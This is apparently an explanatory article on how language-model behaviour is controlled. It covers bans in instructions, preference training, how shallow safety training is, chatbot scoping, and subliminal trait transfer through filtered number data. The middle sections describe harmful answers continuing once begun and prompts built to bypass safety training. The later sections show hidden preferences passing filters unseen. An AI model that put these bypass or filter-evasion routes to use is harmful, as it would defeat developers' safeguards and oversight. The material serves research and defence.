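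In another test, Rana replaced some of the late activations with ones from a run that had no instruction. This weakened the instruction's effect, which was in those activations. In cases where the model had obeyed, the probability of the banned word rose by as much as 0.38.

Naming the word in the ban sometimes made it more probable, which happened in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. Rana suggests banning a category instead, such as cities rather than Paris, but didn't test whether that works. The task was also unusually hard, because a question about the capital of France has no other good one-word answer, whereas a writer who can't say "goblin" has plenty of alternatives. A model of this size would probably follow the ban more often in ordinary prose.

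For critical uses, Rana recommends a filter as well as an instruction, and the two work well together. If the model answers a question with the banned word 90% of the time, resampling alone would need ten tries on average to get an answer without it. If an instruction first reduced that rate to 44%, resampling would need fewer than two.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models an instruction not to mention something, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of the forbidden word. It often rose, most of all when the other text was about a related subject. But the rise was measured against the word's probability after the longest texts, so some of it may only reflect that the word had appeared more recently. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, had never learned to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B,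 one of the most recent of the nine, showed little or no rise, which suggests that the problem may be smaller in current models.

### The white bear experiments

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that telling people not to think of a white bear can make the thought more prominent. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to find out whether a model that avoids a word has also stopped representing the idea.

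The 136 short tasks were built around 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm, and each task came in five versions. The table gives the wording for the white bear, but its numbers are averages over all the concepts. "Similarity" measures how close the answer's meaning was to the concept.

| Added to "Describe an arctic environment." | Probe reading at layer 1 | Similarity | Answers naming the concept |
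|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.160 | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| "Include white bear in the description." | 0.761 | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| "Do not mention white bear." | 0.792 | 0.284 | 0% |
| The same ban, with a description instead of the name | 0.664 | 0.282 | 0% |
| "Do not mention flowers." | not given | 0.299 | 12.3% |

The readings come from a linear probe for each concept $c$ at each layer:

$$f_c(h) = \sigma(w_c^\top h + b_c)$$

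Here $h$ is the vector of activations, and the probe learns $w_c$ and $b_c$ from texts that involve the concept and similar texts that don't. A reading near 1 means the concept seems to be present. Given one new text of each kind, the probes score the one with the concept higher about 86% to 92% of the time, depending on which tokens' activations they use.

The banned concept was very easy to detect in the activations of the tokens that name or describe it. The reading under the instruction "do not mention" stayed within 0.08 of the reading under "include" at all nine layers that Ramnauth and Scassellati list. They argue from this that suppressing a word differs from suppressing an idea.

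An obvious objection is that a probe should find "white bear" because the words are in the prompt and the model has to read them to obey. The results for layer 0 support this objection. In that layer, each vector represents a single token, and the network has not yet related the tokens to each other. The two prompts that mention the white bear both gave a reading of 0.802, while the prompt with no mention gave 0.219. That gap of 0.58 existed before the model had processed the instruction, and it was almost the same, 0.59, at the last layer.

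The bans that describe the bear as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", without naming it, are meant to answer this objection. Averaged over the layers, the reading in the Llama model was 0.55 for these prompts and 0.14 for prompts with no mention. Mistral-7B (0.46 and 0.09) and Gemma-7B-IT (0.54 and 0.13) gave similar results, so the probes were detecting more than the name. But anyone who reads that description will think of a polar bear, with or without a ban. The study has no prompts that give the description without forbidding anything, so it can't isolate the effect of the ban.

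How the reading changes from layer to layer is more informative. Ramnauth and Scassellati also applied the probes to the last token of the prompt alone, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. The reading for the banned concept peaked within about the first four layers and then faded, while the reading for a concept the model had to include stayed high through the middle and later layers. If the probes were only detecting the concept's name, the two readings should have looked alike. The model seems to represent the banned concept at first and then weaken that representation before it answers. This fits Rana's finding that successful suppression happens in the late layers.

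The early peak may result from the prompts' wording. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" doesn't, and in the early layers the last token probably reflects mostly the words next to it. That would explain why the reading at layer 3 was 0.667 for the ban but only 0.366 for the instruction to include the concept, slightly lower than with no mention. The fading disappeared when the researchers averaged over every token in the prompt, which is expected because that average includes the words of the ban.

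The attention results are weak. The model paid slightly less attention to the concept's name when it was banned than when it was required, about 1.0% of the total compared with 1.2%. A few attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, paid more attention to the name when it was banned, and the strongest of these was in layer 14. That head also paid more attention to the name under the relevant ban than under an unrelated one, but this comparison used only seven pairs of prompts. Its p-value was 0.0057, and about six of the model's 1,024 heads would score that low by chance. Still, the same head ranked first in both comparisons, so it is worth a closer look.

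Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that banned ideas still appeared indirectly in the answers. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. Across all the concepts, answers written under a ban were 0.012 closer in meaning to the banned concept than answers to prompts that didn't mention it. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, a tenth of the effect of asking for the concept outright.

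Answers written under an unrelated ban on flowers were closer to the concept than answers written under a ban on the concept itself, so the rise may come from adding any prohibition to the prompt. The comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers dropped answers that broke the ban on the concept, which left 375 of 408. The 0% in the table may only reflect that rule. If all 33 missing answers named the concept, the true rate was about 8%. The researchers kept answers that named the concept under the flower ban, which raises the average for that group. Even allowing for that, the experiment is poor evidence that a specific banned idea tends to appear in what the model writes.

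## Fine-tuning and preference training

A filter or an instruction has to be in place every time the model runs. Training changes the probabilities the model computes on its own. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training both adjust the model's weights in many small steps to lower a loss, a number that falls as the model does better on the training examples.

### Learning from example answers

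For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, the SFT loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens of the answer before token $t$. If the model gives the right next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.693 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.105.

The ordinary fine-tuning loss has no term for the unwanted answer. A developer can supply thousands of goblin-free answers, but the model will also copy their length, tone and vocabulary. Reversing the sign of the loss on the bad tokens makes them less probable but doesn't control which tokens gain the lost probability, as Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) explain in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*. When they combined the reversed loss with the ordinary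 loss on acceptable tokens, repeated words became 17 times as common on one dataset and 38 times as common on another.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference training uses a good answer and a bad one together. In the older version, the developer first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. The scores should predict people's choices, with $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$ as the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

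$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model as it was after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the two:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

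The penalty is zero when the two models agree, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of distance. Without it, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the model would collapse to that one answer even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers from the model during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a loss that works directly on pairs, with $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one:

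$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the penalty hasn't disappeared. It is built into the loss through the reference model.

For a worked example, let $\beta$ be 0.1, the value that *ScopeIF* (2026) uses to train models to follow precise instructions.

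| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.405 |
| Rejected | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.693 |

Before the step, the model is identical to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.693. After the step, the log-ratios differ by 1.099. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.110, $\sigma(0.110)$ is 0.527, and the loss is about 0.640. Real steps are much smaller. A whole answer also has a tiny probability, but the loss depends only on the ratios.

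DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. In the example, the weight on this pair falls from 0.5 to 0.473 after the step. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

Because only the ratios matter, the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. If its probability dropped from 0.2 to 0.15 and the rejected answer's from 0.4 to 0.1, the loss would again be 0.640, and 0.35 of the probability would have moved to answers that nobody had rated. *ScopeIF* adds a small SFT loss on the preferred answers, which helps keep their probability from falling.

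### Low-rank adapters

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The weights of a layer form matrices, and for a matrix $W_0$ the adapted version is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. Their shared dimension $r$, the rank, is small, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the change. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 has about 151 million numbers, but at rank 4, $B$ and $A$ together have about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

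After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and run the result like any other model. This makes LoRA a training-time method, but it is unusually reversible because anyone who has the adapter can subtract it and recover the original model with all its associations.

### When training and resampling give the same answers

The penalised objective has an exact best solution. For each prompt, it is the reference model's distribution with every answer reweighted according to its reward:

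$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which rewrites the objective in terms of $p^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$$

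Training can't affect the first term on the right. The KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$.

Now suppose the reward does nothing except forbid some answers. Every answer in the accepted set $A$ gets a reward of 0, and every other answer gets $-c$. As $c$ grows, the factor $e^{-c/\beta}$ shrinks towards zero, and the solution becomes

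$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} \quad \text{for } y \in A,$$

and zero for the rest. This is the distribution that resampling produces. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi reach the same formula by asking which distribution stays closest to the original model, in KL divergence, while never producing a forbidden answer.

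A developer who penalises the wrong thing therefore gets the same poor result from training as from a filter, as in the earlier example of stereotypes and a banned word. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a penalty of 1 for the word, ideal training leaves the word in about 0.0005% of answers and a stereotype in half of them.

Resampling can even imitate a graded reward by accepting each answer with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. So in theory, training has no advantage over resampling in what users see for any single prompt. Resampling may be slightly better, because it reaches the target distribution exactly if the number of attempts is unlimited, while a trained model only approximates it.

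### What training adds

One advantage of training is speed, because a well-trained model needs only one try, while resampling may need many. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi also note that filters, special prompts and extra models accumulate as a developer's list of corrections grows, while the work of training is done before release.

The more important difference is that the same weights serve every prompt, so changing them can affect answers to questions that were not in the training data, whereas resampling one answer has no effect on the next. Rafailov and colleagues cite a known benefit of training a model on instructions, which is that it also follows instructions it was never trained on. A developer correcting a fault can hope for the same effect, which matters because no dataset will contain every prompt that triggers the fault.

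Mentions of goblins spread in the same way, from the Nerdy personality to the others. Corrections can have side effects too. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi describe earlier research in which fine-tuning on text filtered to remove toxicity made a model worse at predicting text in general, especially text that mentioned minority groups. The damage grew as training went on. The filtering had probably removed many harmless mentions of those groups along with the insults.

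### What preference training changes inside

Much of the research on this question has studied toxic language. A model's feed-forward networks contain many thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron has a vector, set by the weights. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the network's running total. Some of these vectors make swear words more probable.

In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues suggested that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by lowering the activations of a few neurons that promote toxic text. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on four models, including GPT-2 Medium. They trained each model with DPO on 24,576 preference pairs. They then took the pre-DPO version of each model, set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO, and had it continue 1,199 prompts chosen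 to provoke toxic text. A classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1.

| Model | Untrained | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | All neurons that moved away from toxicity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

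The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, but only about 2.5% in Gemma and 3% in Llama. The early account therefore explains only part of the effect in GPT-2 and very little of it in these newer models.

Yang and colleagues found that DPO had made small changes almost everywhere. The neurons' vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their old versions, where 1 means the same direction. The activations also shifted slightly. A little over half of these shifts reduced toxicity, and the rest increased it. They sorted the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether the vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. The last column of the table shows the effect of changing all four groups together.

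That column is less impressive than it looks because the four groups contain every neuron that DPO moved in the right direction, about half the total, so changing them was almost bound to reduce toxicity. The result is strong evidence that the effect is spread across many neurons, but it doesn't identify which of them matter most.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance might bring them back. The small changes to the weights make this plausible but don't prove it, because many small changes can add up to a large one. The penalty for leaving the reference model is probably one reason the changes are small, since it keeps the model fluent by discouraging large changes of any kind. Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without training. They slightly adjusted the activations of 55% of Mistral's neurons while it ran,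 which lowered its toxicity to 0.125, compared with 0.191 for DPO, but made its other text somewhat worse.

### The first few tokens

Safety training seems to change how an answer begins much more than how it continues. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model's training data evidently included enough refusals for it to continue one, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by teaching the opening phrase.

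"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. As a result, a safety-trained model that has begun a harmful answer often continues it.

Qi and colleagues argue that the training data contains few examples of a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets little training in how to stop after one.

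Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula that supports the same conclusion. The effect of changing the model's next-token scores after a particular opening is proportional to the probability that the model writes that opening, multiplied by $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the answer will turn out acceptable from there. If $q$ is 0.5, $q(1-q)$ is 0.25. After "I apologize, but I cannot", $q$ might be 0.99, which makes $q(1-q)$ about 0.01. Training therefore has most influence while the outcome is still uncertain, which for a refusal means during the first few words.

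Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, identified the 50 tokens that safety training had made most probable in answers to harmful questions, among them "I", "cannot" and "but". When they raised the scores of those tokens in Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Changing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. They infer that safe behaviour relies strongly on the 50 tokens they identified. A second test supports this less well. Blocking those tokens completely raised the success rate only to 41.5%, so most answers were still safe without them. The researchers also tested only harmful prompts, so the model with raised scores may have been refusing everything.

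The natural remedy is to train on the missing examples, which are answers that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that this made models more robust to several kinds of attack. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested whether the improvement lasts far into a harmful answer. After 500 tokens, the ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B almost never stopped, while a version with this training refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the dataset. The improvement is large, but it fades as the answer gets longer.

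*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applies DPO in stages. Across three models, this suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO, so the gain extended beyond the opening. But the measurements stop at token 128 and come from prompts like those used in training, so they don't establish whether the change would last for 500 tokens.

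Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also found that they could detect harm from the models' activations even deep into an answer. They inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and a linear classifier applied to the activations there separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. A monitor built on this classifier stopped nearly all the harmful answers, even after 2,500 tokens, without changing the weights. On this task, an output-level method did better than deeper training.

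All this research is about refusals, which are usually recognisable from the first few words of a response. A goblin metaphor can appear anywhere in a response, so training against it has to change more than the opening.

### Keeping a model to its purpose

Few studies compare prompting, fine-tuning and preference training on the same task. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compares them on an ordinary commercial problem, getting a company's chatbot to do certain jobs and refuse everything else.

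The main comparison used Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one version, the permitted jobs were language tasks such as summarising news, and the training data taught the model to refuse mathematics and programming with "I cannot answer that." Yunis and colleagues then tested the model on those tasks and on two kinds of request it had not been trained to refuse, general knowledge questions and everyday requests such as recipes. They compared these methods:

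- A system prompt that names the permitted jobs. The trained models had this prompt as well.
- SFT on correct answers to permitted requests and refusals of the others.
- DPO on the same material, with the answer and the refusal as a pair.
- Circuit breakers, a form of training that works on activations. It keeps them as they were for permitted requests, and for the others it pushes them until they are unrelated to their old values, so that the model can't produce a normal answer.
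- A probe that reads the activations of the unchanged model and decides whether to let it answer.

| Method | Permitted requests refused | Off-topic requests refused, kinds seen in training | Off-topic requests refused, new kinds | Quality of permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% | 0.25 |
| SFT | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0.46 |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% | 0.21 |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 0.25 |
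| SFT, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 0.46 |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | not given |

Every training method worked well on the kinds of request it had covered. On new kinds, the SFT model refused only 28% of requests, fewer than the model with the system prompt alone. The training was meant to teach the model to refuse everything outside its job, but the model seems to have learned to refuse mathematics and programming instead.

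The ranking of the methods changed somewhat when Yunis and colleagues swapped the tasks, permitting mathematics and programming and training the model to refuse language tasks. On new kinds of request, the model refused 28% with the system prompt, 52% with SFT, 78% with DPO, 93% with the probe and 96% with circuit breakers. SFT may have done better because the training data for refusals was more varied. In separate tests, SFT improved a great deal as the researchers added more kinds of request to refuse, and it became the best method when there were many. Results differed widely between tasks, so small gaps between the averages in the table mean little.

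In an earlier and longer version of the study, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared the activations for each prompt before and after training. SFT and DPO changed the activations only near the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins, while circuit breakers changed them throughout and were also more resistant to prompts designed to bypass the training. This fits the finding about the first few tokens, since SFT and DPO appear to act mainly where the model starts to answer.

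Circuit breakers are hard to tune, however, and a few more or fewer training steps could change the results dramatically. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with SFT or a probe unless the examples to refuse are all similar. The probe does not change the model's weights and did very well on new requests, but it also rejected 19% of the permitted language tasks, which would annoy many customers.

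### Judging the answer as well as the request

Another weakness of training a model to refuse certain requests is that the model may answer or refuse the same question depending on how it is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. It refused the one that sounded suspicious and fully answered the other.

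For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the training rewards. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores how safe the final answer is, $s$, and another how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

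With invented scores for a request that the model shouldn't fulfil, the effect looks like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A refusal with useful, safe alternatives | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A reward for refusing would score the last two answers the same. The product is higher for the more useful one, and because $s$ can take values between 0 and 1, a minor breach lowers the reward less than a serious one. The graders examine the answer, as an output filter does, but their scores are used to update the model's weights. The wording of the request still matters, since OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse anyone who states a clear intent to do harm.

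The best-controlled evidence comes from two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model, which was trained to offer alternatives, was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes and about as safe on the rest. It was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although its mistakes were probably less serious. A model graded the responses on a scale that gave a bare refusal the lowest mark for helpfulness, so training a model to offer alternatives was likely to score well.

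Human reviewers are a better check because they didn't see OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The gain in helpfulness was much clearer. Reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 did better than o3 by a wider margin, but the two models differ in many other ways. In a test on dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

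Other researchers, like OpenAI, are moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on explanations and safer alternatives, and uses steering to pursue the same goal. Neither ALTSTEER's steering nor OpenAI's safe-completion training is designed to remove dangerous information from the model. Safe-completion training rewards GPT-5 for keeping the details out of its answer, whether or not they are still in its weights.

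## What training data passes on beyond its visible content

An output filter doesn't change the model, but a developer can save the answers that pass and train a model on them. This is the only way a filter can affect learned associations, and it is common because developers now train on a great deal of generated text. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point to large synthetic datasets, models refined on their own answers, and web pages that contain more and more model output. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models may have spread partly through answers reused as training data that nobody had filtered for goblins.

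### Training on filtered answers

Suppose a developer collects many answers to a prompt $x$, all of which passed the filter, and uses them for SFT. The answers follow the distribution $q(y \mid x)$ that resampling produces, and the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)] = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

$H(q)$ measures how varied the filtered answers are, and training can't change it. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the filtered data exactly, and such a model would behave as if the filter were still running.

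In the earlier stereotype example, a model trained on the filtered answers would never use the banned word but would still give a stereotype half the time. With the better classifier, it would do so about 20% of the time. Training on filtered answers works on visible traits, but only as well as the filter detects them.

If a model trains on its own answers, everything it learns comes from the filter. Without one, the expected change to the weights is zero, because the model already gives its answers the probabilities with which they occur. With a filter that accepts the set $A$, the average direction of the first training step is

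$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)] = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(A \mid x)$$

which is the direction that raises the chance of passing the filter fastest. The step shrinks with the share of answers that the filter rejects, so a rare fault gives the model little to learn from.

A different model trained on the same answers has much more to learn, because it copies another model's whole distribution. The first model's preferences among acceptable answers remain in the data, since filtering doesn't change how often those answers appear relative to each other.

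### An owl preference passed on in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's output and picks up one of the teacher's traits, although the output never mentions that trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. The researchers tell the teacher in a system prompt that it loves owls. A user gives it five numbers and asks for up to ten more, and it answers "654, 823, 571, 298, 436" and so on. The researchers then train the student, without the system prompt, only on answers that contain nothing but numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

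Most experiments stop after one student. Vo and colleagues continued for ten generations, in three separate chains:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 pairs of questions and answers, with owls in every answer. This copy was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued 30,000 random number sequences, and a filter kept only the answers made up of digits, spaces and basic punctuation.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, using LoRA.
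4. That model continued number sequences in turn, and its filtered answers trained the next fresh copy, up to generation ten.

Only the teacher was trained on text about owls. Each model then answered 20 questions that asked it to choose an animal, three times each, and a word search counted the answers that mentioned owls.

The researchers also measured activations. For each question they subtracted the original model's activations from the new model's, and measured how far the difference pointed along a direction $\hat v$:

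$$\pi(M, x) = \hat v^\top \left[h_M(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x)\right]$$

For each chain, $\hat v$ is the direction in which owl training had moved the teachers of the other two chains, so no chain was measured along a direction derived from its own teacher. The last column of the table gives the reading at layer 24 of 28, as a share of the teacher's.

| Model | System prompt | Answers mentioning owls | Probe reading |
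|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Default | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher | Default | 100% | 100% |
| Generation 1 | Default | 55.6% | about 75% |
| Generation 10 | Default | 21.1% | 57.5% |
| Generation 10 | ChatGPT persona | 1.7% | about 38% |
| Generation 10 | Empty | 0% | about 17% |

More than half of the first students' answers mentioned owls, even though the content filter allowed no letters in their training data. The largest drop came at the first step, when the training data changed from owl text to digits, and the decline slowed after that. The probe readings fit a curve proportional to $k^{-0.11}$, where $k$ is the generation, so each doubling of the chain's length lowers them by about 7%. A curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted the last three to within 0.002. Ten generations are too few to show whether the owl mentions would eventually stop.

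With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the probe reading stayed positive on all 20 questions. The word search worked under the same empty prompt, finding owls in 75% to 87% of the teachers' answers. The students probably didn't mention owls because they had all trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and the preference had become tied to it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the same dependence in individual students. They trained some students on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". At LoRA rank 8, these students named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's own prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. So a developer who tests a model under one system prompt can miss a preference that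 appears under another.

Vo and colleagues tested whether the tenth-generation students still had the preference. They took the average difference between a student's activations and the original model's, and added it to the original model's activations while it ran. With an empty system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, although the students never did. The same procedure produced no mentions of owls with two control chains. In one, the first model had no owl training. In the other, the teacher had answered the number prompts mostly in words, so the filter left only 444 examples.

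This is good evidence that the students' weights still held the preference, but weaker evidence about what the probe measured under the empty prompt. The researchers measured the added difference under the default prompt and scaled it up to about 93% of the typical length of the activations at that layer. The probe also isn't specific to owls. Students in the 444-example chain never picked up the preference, yet their probe readings under the default prompt were 15% to 18% of their teacher's. Under the empty prompt, their readings were close to zero, which makes the positive readings in the main chains harder to dismiss.

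The percentages in the table come from three favourable cases. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, and the researchers chose two of their three chains because that share was high. When they cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, owl mentions fell from 36.7% to 3.9% on an older set of questions, close to the original model's rate of 2.5%. A strict filter can therefore prevent the transfer by leaving too little data to train on, at least until the developer generates more.

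### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain most of the effect with a single vector. A system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations by a fairly constant amount. With $s$ for the system prompt, the average shift is

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{cat}}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

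and the shift that training produces in the student is

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Removing $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model made it favour cats without any training.

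Adding the cat vector to a model makes it talk about cats. It also slightly changes which numbers the model tends to produce, because of how that model's weights happen to be set. The filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the change in the numbers. The student can best match those numbers by learning the same vector, which also gives it the tendency to talk about cats.

A short calculation shows why this kind of filtering doesn't help. Let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ with respect to the original model's activations, and suppose the teacher is the original model with a small vector $v$ added. Compare a student trained on the teacher's filtered answers with one trained on the original model's filtered answers. To first order, the teacher's data gives the student's activations an extra push of $Cv$, where $C$ is the covariance of $g(y)$ over the accepted answers. The part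 of the push that points along $v$ is

$$v^\top C v = \text{Var}_{y \sim q}\left(v^\top g(y)\right) \ge 0$$

A variance can't be negative, so the push is towards the teacher's vector unless the vector has no effect on which accepted answers the teacher favours. To stop the transfer, a filter would have to even out those preferences, and removing every mention of cats doesn't do that. Blank and colleagues measured the gradients in a real model and found a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector.

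The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. The researchers tried 16 animals, and the more readily a vector could make the original model favour an animal, the more the preference tended to transfer. A vector couldn't induce a preference for four of the animals, including raccoons and frogs, and the student didn't acquire any of those preferences. The explanation is incomplete, however, because adding the student's vector to the original Qwen model produced a weaker preference for cats than training did.

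Because the odd preferences among numbers depend on a model's particular weights, the teacher and student usually have to be related. When Blank and colleagues steered another model, OLMo, with its own animal and emotion vectors, OLMo became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits. Feng and colleagues transferred a preference between different base models, but only weakly. Preferences transfer between models more easily when the training data consists of ordinary written answers instead of numbers, probably because such answers keep faint hints of the preference, which people and judge models can often spot.

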